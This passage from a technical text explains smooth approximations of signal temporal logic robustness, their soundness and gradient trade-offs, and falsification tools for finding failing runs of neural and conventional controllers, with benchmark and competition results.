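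This bound is loose for a long recording. Eight seconds at 0.01 s per sample give 801 arguments, and log(801) is 6.7, so with k = 1 the smoothed gap margin can be up to 6.7 m too low. Limiting the error to 0.05 m requires a k of about 134. A violation of 6 m then produces exp(804), which overflows double-precision arithmetic. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Han, Verhagen and Tumova, 2025) identifies this instability as a drawback of a large k. Programmers can avoid the overflow by subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards. A sharp approximation still behaves much like the kink it replaced, because the gradient shifts abruptly from one sample to another when their margins change by a few multiples of 1/k.

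When operators are nested, their errors add. A minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its arguments, so the error at one operator is at most its own log(m)/k plus the largest error among its parts. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, used a similar recursion to compare several smoothings. In the magnet requirement from the previous section, sampled every 0.01 s, the outer "always" covers 3,601 moments, the implication has 2 parts, "eventually" covers 201 moments and the inner "always" covers 101. The two minima can lower the score by up to (8.2 + 4.6)/k = 12.8/k, and the two maxima can raise it by up to (0.7 + 5.3)/k = 6.0/k. No run of that benchmark can score much above 0.035 if the command ever equals 1, and even keeping the upward error below 0.03 requires k = 200.

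An engineer should also move every "not" down to the predicates before smoothing, because a "not" higher in the formula would turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

### A failing run with a passing score

Suppose the braking car is still rolling at 0.3 m/s after 8 s. The margins for the stopping clause F[0,8](speed ≤ 0.1) are −9.9, −7.4, −3.9, −0.9 and −0.2. Its exact robustness is their maximum, −0.2, so the run fails. With k = 1, the exponentials of the margins are 0.00005, 0.0006, 0.0202, 0.4066 and 0.8187. Their sum is 1.2462, and its logarithm is +0.22.

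A failing run has a positive score, and it stays positive for the whole formula, since the smoothed gap clause scores 2.68 and the smooth "and" of 2.68 and 0.22 is 0.14. Log-sum-exp robustness is therefore called unsound, meaning it can be positive when the exact robustness is not. A larger k removes this false pass, and any k above about 1.5 is enough here. To guarantee this from the error bound alone, without looking at the margins, k must exceed log(5)/0.2, which is about 8, or about 33 for a recording with 801 samples.

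One repair is to subtract log(m)/k from every smooth maximum, so that it can no longer exceed the true one. Gilpin and colleagues keep smin, which already errs on the low side, and replace the maximum by an average:

(a₁·exp(k·a₁) + … + aₘ·exp(k·aₘ)) / (exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·aₘ)).

An average can't exceed the largest value it averages, so this is sound for every k. For the rolling car with k = 1, the numerator is −0.6136, and dividing by 1.2462 gives −0.49. The table shows the three versions on the same clause, whose exact robustness is −0.20.

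| Sharpness k | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp minus log(5)/k | Softmax-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.89 | −0.34 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

A sound approximation can be negative even when the clause is satisfied. If the car does stop, the exact robustness of the clause is +0.1, but the weighted average with k = 1 is −0.22. A planner that requires a positive score would reject this run, and a search that stops at the first negative score would report a failure that did not happen.

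A second drawback of the average is that raising a margin can lower it. Its slope in aᵢ is the weight of aᵢ times (1 + k·(aᵢ − average)), which is negative for any margin more than 1/k below the average. For the rolling car the slope at 4 s is −0.04, so driving more slowly at that moment would lower the score for stopping. The effect is small here and shrinks as k grows. Gilpin and colleagues also bound the error, but their bound depends on the margins. In this example it allows an error of 6.5, while the actual error is 0.29. Han and colleagues show that tuning can't eliminate the error, because the smooth minimum of two or more values is always too low and the weighted average is too low whenever the values differ.

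### Averages that keep the sign

Another line of work preserves only the sign of the exact robustness value, without closely approximating the value itself. Arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, introduced by Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta in 2019, scores an "and" by a geometric mean when every margin is positive and by an arithmetic mean of the violations otherwise. It is sound, and all samples contribute to it. Its gradient is undefined where it switches between the two means. Gilpin and colleagues point out that gradient methods are therefore not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum.

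Cumulative robustness, another proposal from 2019, adds up scores over time. For "eventually", its positive part sums the positive margins in the window, so a car that has stopped for two samples scores twice as much as one that has stopped for one. This favours staying in a good state, but the total depends on the sampling rate and the window length. The positive part is also zero for every failing run, so a search among failing runs needs a separate negative part to guide it.

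The generalized-mean construction that Uzun and Açıkmeşe use removes the undefined gradient. For an "and" of n margins, write pᵢ for margin i if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ for margin i if it is negative and 0 otherwise. With a small constant c > 0 the score is

√( (cⁿ + p₁²·p₂²·…·pₙ²)^(1/n) ) − √( c + (q₁² + … + qₙ²)/n ).

If any margin is negative, the product is zero and the first root is √c. The second root is larger, so the score is negative. If no margin is negative, the second root is √c and the first is at least as large, so the score is zero or positive. The sign is therefore correct for every c, and the score is smooth. An "or" uses the same formula with all signs reversed.

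The score does not preserve the size of the exact robustness. With c close to zero, the stopping clause scores −2.20 for the car rolling at 0.3 m/s and +0.04 for the car that stops, whereas the exact values are −0.20 and 0.10. The score therefore can't give the radius of the safe tube from the previous section.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend the formula to continuous time so that violations between samples also count. They replace the sum with an integral and the product with the exponential of an averaged logarithm, and the simulator accumulates both as extra state variables. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they add a small ε inside it, which they say makes the result only approximately exact. For "always", the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose the gap margin is 3 m for 8 s, except for 0.08 s when it is −0.5 m. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and c near zero, the first root is 2.77 and the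 second is 0.05, so a violating run scores +2.7. The intrusion is too short to lower the averaged logarithm enough, and no ε representable in double precision would change the sign. They suggest adding safety buffers and giving the violation integral more weight, or dropping the logarithmic term. Their own examples enforce "always" through the accumulated violation alone, which is safe against brief intrusions but gives no credit for a larger margin.

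In the largest example, a simulated quadrotor must visit two moving waypoints and pass through three moving gaps. The optimiser found a flight of 7.3 s from an initial guess of 10 s. The paper reports no comparison with a competing method. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) avoids ε by evaluating the original formula at the numerical integrator's small internal steps, which requires storing the states and their derivatives at every step.

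### Exactness through extra variables

Han and colleagues remove the approximation error by replacing minimums and maximums with equivalent constraints in the optimisation problem. A minimum is at least δ exactly when every argument is at least δ, so a constraint on a minimum becomes one constraint on each argument. A maximum is at least δ exactly when some weighted average of the arguments, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is at least δ. The solver chooses those weights along with the trajectory. For the car rolling at 0.3 m/s, every weighted average of the five margins is at most −0.2, so no choice of weights can produce a false pass.

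They compared this exact reformulation with an integer formulation and with Gilpin's smoothing, whose k they tuned by grid search. They used four robot navigation tasks, each at three planning horizons, with a time limit of 600 s. The integer solver timed out on 6 of the 12 problems and the reformulation on one. Wherever the reformulation finished, it reached a lower cost than the smoothing. On a puzzle with doors and a horizon of 50 steps, the reformulation reached a cost of 12.6 in 569 s, while the smoothing reached 14.0 in 10 s. At the shortest horizon, both methods started from the integer solver's optimum, so the reformulation's solving times of 0.01 to 0.03 s there mean little. On a nonlinear problem with 100 random starts, the reformulation failed to find a solution 19 times and the smoothing 14 times. Their best trajectories had almost the same exact robustness, 0.80 for the reformulation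 and 0.79 for the smoothing.

The method suits a planner that already works with constraints. It is less suited to training networks, because every training run would have its own set of weights to solve for.

### When good samples drown out the bad ones

Spreading the gradient over all samples cures locality, but it can go too far. Suppose a cyclist comes 0.1 m too close to the car for 0.1 s of an 8 s recording, and the gap margin is 0.4 m the rest of the time. At 0.01 s per sample that makes 10 violating samples and 790 harmless ones. Under log-sum-exp, the violating samples together receive

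10 / (10 + 790·exp(−0.5k))

of the gradient. For k = 1 that is 2%, and for k = 10 it is 65%. The rest goes to moments at which nothing was wrong, and a longer recording makes the share smaller still.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, designed a smoothing against this dilution. Their smooth maximum chooses nonnegative weights pᵢ that add up to 1 so as to maximise

p₁·a₁ + … + pₘ·aₘ − (γ/2)·(p₁² + … + pₘ²),

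and then adds γ/(2m). Without the squared terms, all the weight would go to the largest argument. The squares penalise concentration, so arguments close to the largest share the weight, and everything below a threshold gets a weight of exactly zero. For the rolling car with γ = 1, the weights are 0.85 at 8 s, 0.15 at 6 s and zero before that, and the score is −0.58.

The score never exceeds the true maximum and lies at most γ/2 below it, however many samples there are. A mirrored version does the same for minima, so robustness built from the two is sound, and if it is positive, the exact robustness is at least as large. If n violating samples lie a gap Δ below all the others, they receive at least a share min(1, n·Δ/γ) of the gradient, however long the recording is. With γ chosen to give the same worst-case error as log-sum-exp, the cyclist's 10 samples receive 38% of the gradient instead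 of 2% in one case, and all of it instead of 65% in the other.

Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that must stay out of a red disc until it reaches a green one. On one path, the robot cuts 0.015 m into the red disc and then waits just outside it for either 3 s or 130 s. On the other, it passes the disc safely at a distance of 0.3 m. The table gives each method's score for the two paths and the violating samples' share of the gradient for the short and long waits. The last column gives the exact robustness of the path an optimiser returned when minimising effort while keeping the smooth score at zero or above.

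| Method | Violating path (exact −0.015) | Safe path (exact 0.300) | Gradient share, 3 s → 130 s | Optimised path, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.024 | 0.357 | 0.68 → 0.19 | −0.058 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.076 | 0.258 | 0.68 → 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Geometric and arithmetic means | −0.0001 | 1.69 | 0.04 → 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Power means of order 10 | −0.009 | 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.60 | below 0.001 |
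| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 0.214 | 1 → 1 | 0.087 |

Because the score is unsound, the optimiser returned a path that satisfies its constraint but cuts 0.058 m into the disc. The false pass comes from the "until" operator. The violation happens before the time window opens, so every moment in the window has the same score of −0.015, and log-sum-exp has its largest error when the values are equal. The two kinds of mean give the right sign but leave no safety margin, because the optimal path with a score of zero just touches the disc.

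A second test used a seven-joint robot arm beside a person, with planning horizons up to 40 s. Starting from a slightly violating motion, the optimiser reached an exactly satisfying one after a median of 1 update with sparsemax or the sharper means, and after 17 with sound log-sum-exp. However, sparsemax is the more pessimistic of the two lower bounds. At the settings used, it scored the arm's motion 0.17 too low, compared with 0.13 for sound log-sum-exp, so it rejects more acceptable motions. Three of the 32 sparsemax optimisations at 40 s did not satisfy their own constraint within 100 updates. A sample with zero weight also has no effect on the gradient, even when it is about to become critical.

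The zeros also save computing time. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, planned the motions of two robot arms that share a workspace. With 400 time steps, the zeros cut the number of derivative products needed to compute the solver's second derivatives from 1,204 to 63. Solves that started from the previous plan ran 6.4 to 27 times faster than solves using sound log-sum-exp in a standard solver.

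### Recordings that have not finished

A controller that replans while driving has to score an unfinished run. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) uses three verdicts: true (+1), unknown (0) and false (−1). A predicate is unknown near its threshold, and so is any part of a time window that lies beyond the available data.

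Such verdicts are constant almost everywhere, so their gradient is zero there. Polynomials can reproduce the truth tables exactly and are smooth in between. For "and" the polynomial is ½(x + y + xy − x² − y² + x²y²). But if y is unknown (y = 0), it reduces to ½(x − x²), which falls once x exceeds ½, so maximising it would push a nearly true predicate away from true. Matheu and colleagues therefore treat every verdict as random. They add noise to each predicate, carry the mean and mean square of the verdict through the formula, and use them to compute a smooth probability that the formula is true. The rules for combining these numbers assume independent inputs, but a sample that falls into several windows is used more than once, so the result is better read as a score than as a true probability.

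For a robot arm that picks up, inspects and drops an item, the optimiser found a plan with a score of 0.9998 in 4.7 minutes. When the arm had to replan beside a moving human hand, each solve took 2.4 to 3.5 s, far too slow for real-time control with a step of 0.05 s. The task ended with the verdict true, and the safety rule ended as unknown, with a score of 0.80 for not having been violated. The experiments include no comparison with a robustness-based method.

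### From the score back to the controller

A smooth score gives slopes in the recorded signals. Training needs slopes in the network's weights, and a search needs them in the friction or the braking margin. Write θ for any such parameter, s(t) for the state at step t, f for the plant and η for the network. The chain rule gives

slope of the score in θ = Σₜ (slope of the score in s(t)) · (ds(t)/dθ),

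and, because each state depends on the one before it,

ds(t+1)/dθ = A(t) · ds(t)/dθ + direct effect of θ at step t,

where A(t) = ∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂u · ∂η/∂s combines the plant's response to its state with the network's. Automatic differentiation computes all this in one backward pass through the run, provided that every step of the computation has a derivative.

The formula's part of that pass is now routine. STLCG, a toolbox by Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, expresses the robustness rules as a graph of operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and its successor STLCG++ evaluates the time windows in parallel. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) note that both tools assume evenly spaced samples, while their own program accepts any spacing. They specified the smooth robustness and its derivative in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved the derivative correct, and generated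 the code automatically from the specification. In their case study, a medical robot has 50 s to fetch medicine, deliver it and return without hitting furniture. They started with a path of straight lines sampled at 50 irregular times, and 500 gradient steps produced a path that satisfies the requirement. They don't report a baseline or the final robustness value.

GradSTL's soundness proof covers only the limit of infinite sharpness, so it doesn't exclude a false pass like the braking car's at the finite sharpness used in training. The smooth formulas also turn checks on the time window into numbers. For "always", every sample before the last contributes the larger of its robustness and the time left until the window opens, which is negative once the window is open. A sample 1 s into the window therefore contributes at least −1, however severe the violation. The formula thus compares seconds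 with metres, mixing units as in the previous section.

Predicates can also leave robustness without a usable gradient. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentiable SpaTiaL* that standard geometry software uses branches and true-or-false operations to decide whether two objects overlap, which leaves the gradient undefined or zero. They rebuilt distance, overlap and containment for polygons from smooth operations.

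The simulator is usually the hardest part to make differentiable. Suppose the simulator in the braking example checks every 0.01 s whether the gap is small enough to brake. At 10 m/s the gap shrinks by 0.1 m between checks, so a slightly larger braking margin usually triggers the brakes at the same check as before and leaves the final gap unchanged. The final gap is therefore a step function of the margin, with steps of 0.1 m. Automatic differentiation returns a slope of zero, even though the final gap grows on average by 1 m per metre of margin. Replacing the on-off switch with a steep but smooth one restores a usable slope.

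If the simulator can't be differentiated, an engineer can estimate the gradient by rerunning it with each parameter slightly changed. This is practical for a few parameters, such as three operating conditions, but not for a million weights. The alternative is to train a network to imitate the simulator and use the gradient of that learned surrogate, which is easy to compute. This gradient is only as accurate as the surrogate, so the engineer has to test each promising candidate in the real simulator.

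Gradients can vanish or explode over long runs, because the derivative of a late state with respect to an early command contains the product of all the A(t) in between. After 800 steps, a disturbance falls to 0.03% of its original size if each factor shrinks it by 1%, and grows almost 2,900-fold if each factor enlarges it by 1%. A stable closed loop tends to shrink disturbances, which leaves training with little gradient from a late clause to early actions, while an unstable loop tends to enlarge them. Changing the smoothing of the formula does not affect these products.

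Even a correct gradient describes only small changes around one run. At a friction coefficient of 0.34, just outside the braking network's faulty band, the slope of the final gap with respect to friction is zero, so a gradient search that starts there does not move towards the nearby crashes. Inside the band, at 0.4, the gap changes by about 0.3 m for each 0.01 change in friction, and a search that starts there quickly finds worse crashes.

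### Which score to steer by and which to judge by

Any smooth score, even an unsound one, can guide a search or a training run if someone checks the outcome, because a misleading score then wastes only time. But a planner that accepts the first trajectory with a nonnegative score needs a sound approximation. For long recordings with short violations, sparsemax or a sharp power mean keeps more of the gradient on the violation. Log-sum-exp is the simplest to program and is often sufficient for training, where an engineer can start with a small k and raise it as the controller improves.

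The verdict on a run should come from exact robustness, computed with the ordinary minimum and maximum on the recorded signals. A positive sound score guarantees a pass at the samples, but a run can also pass with a negative score, as the car that stopped and scored −0.22 did. The exact check takes one more pass over the recording and can save work. In the robot-arm test with sparsemax, the motion satisfied the exact requirement after 1 or 2 updates, but the solver's own smoothed constraint took 10 to 20, so a program that checked the exact score after each update could have stopped much earlier. Damera and colleagues planned motions for two arms with the smooth score, then computed the exact score on the motion the arms carried out in simulation. All 54 constraints held, and the smallest robustness among those that keep the arms out of each other's way was 0.28.

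## Searching for a failing run

Once every run has a score, looking for a failure becomes a minimisation problem. Falsification tools repeat the same loop:

1. Describe a test by a list of numbers, such as a friction coefficient, a sensor delay and the pedal position at several moments.
2. Simulate the closed loop with those numbers and compute the robustness of the run.
3. If the robustness is negative, stop and replay the run on an independent checker.
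4. Otherwise use the scores so far to choose another test, until the budget of simulations runs out.

### From signals to numbers

Friction in the braking example is a single number, but a pedal position over 50 s is a function of time with infinitely many possible shapes. Testers reduce it to values at a few fixed times, called control points, and a rule for filling in the values between them. The rule may hold each value until the next control point or interpolate smoothly.

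*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard model of a car with automatic transmission, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 s. Seven control points describe the throttle and three the brake, so a test is a vector of ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the window and a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle at all seven gives 120.2 and a robustness of −0.2, which is a violation. The two inputs are identical until the third control point at 16.7 s.

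The choice of control points limits which failures a search can find. If the pedal can change only every 5 s, the search cannot find a failure that requires two changes within a second.

### Choosing the next test

Suppose a tester of the braking car varies friction from 0.2 to 0.8 and sensor delay from 0 to 0.15 s. The car keeps moving at 10 m/s during the delay, so wherever the network's estimate is right, the final gap is 2 − 10 · delay metres, which is at least 0.5 metres. For friction between 0.35 and 0.5, where the estimate is wrong, the car crashes whatever the delay.

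Simulated annealing starts from a random vector and changes it slightly at random. It keeps any change that lowers the score, and it keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. An increase of 0.2 m has an 82% chance of being kept at T = 1 and a 14% chance at T = 0.1. Early on, the search can move across the whole range of frictions, and later it settles near the lowest score it has reached.

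CMA-ES draws a batch of vectors from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretches it in the directions that lowered the score. If it started near a friction of 0.7, it would soon shift towards longer delays, but the scores would not guide it towards the faulty band, because friction does not affect the score outside the band.

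In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) report that CMA-ES found a violation of one requirement for the transmission model in 12 of 50 runs of 2,500 simulations each. When they added a second clause to the requirement, none of the runs found a violation. The clause changed the robustness scores, but the same failing test still violated the requirement. When a requirement depends on the gear, which takes only four values, robustness is constant over large regions and CMA-ES almost always stops immediately.

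Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each test so that it needs fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For each untested vector, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty that grows with the distance from earlier tests. A common rule picks the vector with the lowest value of prediction minus twice the uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 ± 0.1 for a dry road with a long delay and 1.5 ± 1.2 for a friction of 0.4, which is untested. The values are 0.3 and −0.9, so the rule selects the friction of 0.4, and the car crashes in that test. Ψ-TaLiRo, a Python toolbox, draws 100 tests first and then continues with a method of this kind.

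Bayesian optimisation models only the score. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) points out that it copes poorly with many input parameters. The alternative is a surrogate, a model of the system itself that takes little compute to run. ARIsTEO runs the real simulator once and fits a simple equation that predicts the next output from recent outputs and inputs. It searches this surrogate for a failing test and tries the result on the real simulator. If the real system passes, the counterexample was spurious, so ARIsTEO refits the surrogate with the new data and searches again. It is designed for models that take hours to simulate once. FlexiFal works in a similar loop but fits a decision tree that predicts robustness directly from the inputs.

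Kötz and colleagues use a neural ODE, in which a neural network computes how fast the state changes. After each real run, they retrain the network on all runs so far and convert it into a compact formula. An optimiser then looks for the input with the lowest log-sum-exp robustness according to that formula. In one example, the predicted robustness was −2.13 and the real system's was −2.01.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reinforcement learning agent builds the input during the run by reading the system's output at each time step and choosing the next input. The simulator then advances by one step, and the agent receives a reward computed from the run so far and the requirement. Over many runs, the agent learns which inputs lead towards a violation.

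Ordinary robustness is a poor reward for an "always" requirement. If a following car comes within 3 m of the car ahead, falls back to 10 m and closes in again to 4 m, the smallest gap so far stays at 3 m throughout the second approach, so the reward does not change. CRLFal, a 2026 tool, instead rewards each step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. One network proposes inputs and another estimates the rewards they will lead to.

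ForeSee searches over the formula as well as the inputs, using the branch-by-branch QB-robustness described earlier. It picks a branch, runs CMA-ES on that branch's score for 10 generations, records the result and picks again. Each branch's average result gets a bonus that shrinks the more often ForeSee tries the branch, so ForeSee spends most of its search time on promising branches but still tries the others.

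GLLMPro uses a language model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, to choose tests. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores so far. The model returns up to eight tests with short reasons, and the program discards any that break the input limits or repeat an earlier test. Unlike a numerical optimiser, the model can use the signal names. For example, to push "speed" above 120 with "throttle" and "brake", it can suggest full throttle and no brake before seeing any scores.

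Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, whose prompts also include the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness. It needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and on six it typically succeeded at the first attempt. Some of this performance may come from recall of training data, since researchers have published on these benchmarks for years. The tool will probably perform worse on a new controller with uninformative signal names.

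### Tools built for conventional controllers

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the established tools still worked on learned controllers. They collected nine Simulink systems from seven domains, each with a conventional controller, and trained replacement controllers by reinforcement learning. They ran four search algorithms from two toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, against each system's hard safety requirement, with 30 trials per algorithm and 300 simulations per trial. For some of the controllers, the table shows how many of the 30 trials found a violation.

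| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | Restarting search (SOAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Engine fuel, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, each of three learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, each of two learned | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

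Song and colleagues concluded that the existing methods were not effective enough for AI controllers. In the fuel-control results, some searches did miss real failures. Nelder–Mead needed about 7 simulations to falsify the learned controller, while simulated annealing and SOAR missed the failure in all 60 trials. But Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES also missed the conventional controller's failures, so the learned component isn't clearly the cause. The zeros for the chemical reactor are ambiguous, because the learned controllers may be safer there. For parking, the learned controllers were easier to falsify and failed in the first simulation. The study therefore supports its other finding more firmly, that every algorithm missed some failure that another one found.

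The same study tested hybrid controllers that switch at random between a conventional and a learned controller. For fuel control, none of the four algorithms found a failing run when the controller switched every 0.1 s, but when it switched every 1 s, Nelder–Mead found one in 29 of 30 trials and CMA-ES in all 30.

Later researchers responded to the call for methods that use the network. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), FalsifyAI was the first coverage-guided falsification method for neural controllers. Coverage measures how much of a network's behaviour the tests have exercised. FalsifyAI's outer loop keeps a queue of input signals chosen for their coverage, and its inner loop searches for neighbouring signals with lower robustness. Coverage therefore guides the search towards new behaviour even where robustness is flat. Other groups continued to treat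 the whole control loop as a black box and built better surrogates of it, with strong results on the neural benchmarks described below.

### The 2026 competition

In the falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, developers ran eight tools on their own machines, ten times on each requirement they entered, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. They submitted the failing inputs, and an independent program checked that the inputs stayed within the permitted ranges, that the run violated the requirement and that any robustness value agreed with the verdict.

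The checks exposed several problems. FalCAuN, which learns a finite-state model of the system, samples signals only at discrete moments, and the checker rejected some of its counterexamples because of how the signals behaved between samples. ARIsTEO's throttle angles were just under the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees, but were rounded up to exactly 61.2 in the export file. The checker also failed to confirm the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reported the same disagreement a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. They inspected the tests by hand and found them correct, but had no time to find out why the checker disagreed.

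The organisers named no overall winner, partly because the tools competed under different conditions. ATheNA combines robustness with a score written by an engineer, and its developers reverse-engineered each benchmark to write that score. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial. Ψ-TaLiRo split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, and its results were carried over from 2025.

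The baseline is uniform random testing, which draws every control point independently and ignores the scores. The table gives results for two transmission requirements when the inputs could change at most once every 5 s. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of 10 and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials.

| Method | Speed below 120 for the first 20 s | If engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for the first 8 s |
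|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 9 (294) |
| CRLFal | 10 (31) | 10 (53) |
| FlexiFal | no result | 10 (265) |
| ForeSee | 8 (473) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,132) | 6 (782) |

Random testing found no failing run for the first requirement, but on the second it succeeded in more trials than four of the guided tools. To exceed 120 in 20 s, the car needs nearly full throttle at several control points in a row, and uniform draws seldom produce that. If it needed throttle in the top tenth of the range at four control points, only one random test in 10,000 would qualify, even ignoring the brake.

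Sampling from a different random distribution can remove much of this handicap. Ernst and Fejlek ran 40 transmission requirements ten times each. Uniform random testing succeeded in 237 of the 400 trials, and random testing that favours extreme and simple inputs succeeded in 359. Their own method, which ignores robustness and perturbs earlier inputs to reach outputs not seen before, succeeded in 385. On a model of five cars following one another, the random method that favours extremes succeeded in 179 of 180 trials, and theirs succeeded in 175. A guided tool that beats only uniform random testing may therefore do so mainly by trying extreme inputs.

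### The magnet and the steam condenser

Two of the competition's systems have a neural controller and requirements explained earlier. The magnet must return to within 0.005 + β · |Ref| of its commanded height, where β is 0.03 in the standard requirement and 0.04 in a looser one. For a command of 2, this tolerance grows from 0.065 to 0.085. The command can jump as often as every 3 s in the "flexible" columns and consists of exactly three constant segments in the "fixed" columns. A dash means the competition has no result.

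| Method | β = 0.03, flexible | β = 0.03, fixed | β = 0.04, flexible | β = 0.04, fixed | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | – | – | – |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 0 | 4 (358) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | 0 | 1 (305) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 9 (326) | 5 (809) | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158) | – | 10 (170) | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

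The controller is easy to falsify at the standard tolerance. With flexible commands, random testing took an average of 39 simulations to find a violation, fewer than any tool that succeeded in every trial. ARIsTEO's mean of 25 is lower but excludes its seven failed trials. If each of those trials used its full budget, ARIsTEO ran about 3,500 simulations per violation found.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures the difficulty of a problem by the percentage of random runs that fail. With flexible commands, it took a mean of 39 random simulations to find a failure, which corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 2.6%. With fixed commands, the mean was 277, or about 0.4%. These estimates are rough because they come from ten trials, but they provide a baseline for judging the tools' results.

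Slightly loosening the tolerance made violations much harder for some tools to find. Ψ-TaLiRo went from ten successes to none for both kinds of command, and ATheNA went from ten to none for one kind and one for the other. ForeSee still found violations in 9 trials with flexible commands, and GLLMPro in all 10 with fixed ones, with almost the same search effort as before. How rare violations seem at the looser tolerance therefore depends on the tool. The competition has no random baseline for this tolerance, so the results don't show how much the guidance helped. ForeSee did worse on a third magnet requirement, which describes how the magnet must settle in the first 3 s. With fixed commands, it failed in all ten trials, while random testing succeeded in eight.

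FReaK, which was absent in 2026, had already done better in the 2025 competition. It fits a linear surrogate to the system, computes the states that the surrogate can reach, and uses an integer solver to find the least robust run among them. It falsified the looser magnet requirement in every trial, with a mean of 31 simulations for flexible commands and 534 for fixed ones.

Kötz and colleagues found a failing run in all ten trials, after a mean of only 2.4 experiments, but their optimiser could change the command every 0.2 s, which the competition's rules forbid. In their failing runs, the command changes so rapidly that the magnet never settles. To meet the requirement, the magnet must stay on target for a full second. No controller can achieve this if the command jumps between 1 and 3 more than once a second, because no height is within tolerance of both. A violation that depends on such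 commands doesn't reveal a weakness in the network, so a tester should set realistic limits on the inputs before searching.

The steam condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 s. No tool with a 2026 result found a violation, and FalCAuN also entered and found none. The year's two newcomers, CRLFal and GLLMPro, have no result, and neither does random testing. The requirement can be violated, however. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials with freely chosen inputs, after a mean of 45 simulations, and the checker confirmed every one. The model, the requirement and the permitted range of steam flow were the same in both years.

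### What an unsuccessful search is worth

In 2026, five tools made ten attempts each on the condenser with freely chosen inputs, and the rules allowed them up to 75,000 simulations in total. They found no failing run, which a reader could take for strong evidence of safety without FReaK's earlier result. Repeating a search ten times protects against bad luck in its random draws, but not against a flaw that all ten trials share, such as an uninformative score or control points in the wrong places.

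If a fraction p of the operating conditions fails, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which a later section turns into a bound on the failure rate. The formula requires every test to be drawn from the same stated distribution, regardless of earlier results. A guided search doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses each score to decide where to test next. Its chance of missing a failure depends on how the score varies over the whole range of operating conditions, which the tester doesn't know.

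In the braking example, a local search that starts on a dry road with a friction of 0.7 would increase the delay to 0.15 s and then stay near that point, where the car stops with half a metre to spare. It could record 1,500 passes with a lowest score of 0.5, even though the car crashes on a quarter of the friction range. Twenty independent draws from that range would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one crash. Running the local search for more simulations would hardly help, since almost all would repeat nearly the same test.

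The proportion of crashes in a successful search does not estimate the failure rate on the road either, because the search is designed to find crashes. A search that finds the faulty band and keeps exploring it might log crashes in half of its runs. One confirmed crash does prove that the requirement can fail.

For some problems, no one knows whether a failing run exists. The competition includes a synthetic model called SB2, which its designers trained from example signals, and no tool falsified it in 2025 or 2026. The model may always meet its requirement, or every tool may have missed the failures, and a tester can't tell which from the search results. A tester can learn something about the search by planting a known fault, such as a wrong distance estimate in a narrow band of frictions, and checking whether the search finds it. Success would only show that the search can find faults of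 that kind.

A sensible plan therefore divides the testing budget between a guided search and random tests. The guided search comes first, since finding a crash early saves further testing and gives the designer something to repair. If it finds nothing, the tester draws a separate set of random tests from a distribution fixed in advance and bases any claim about the failure rate on those tests alone.

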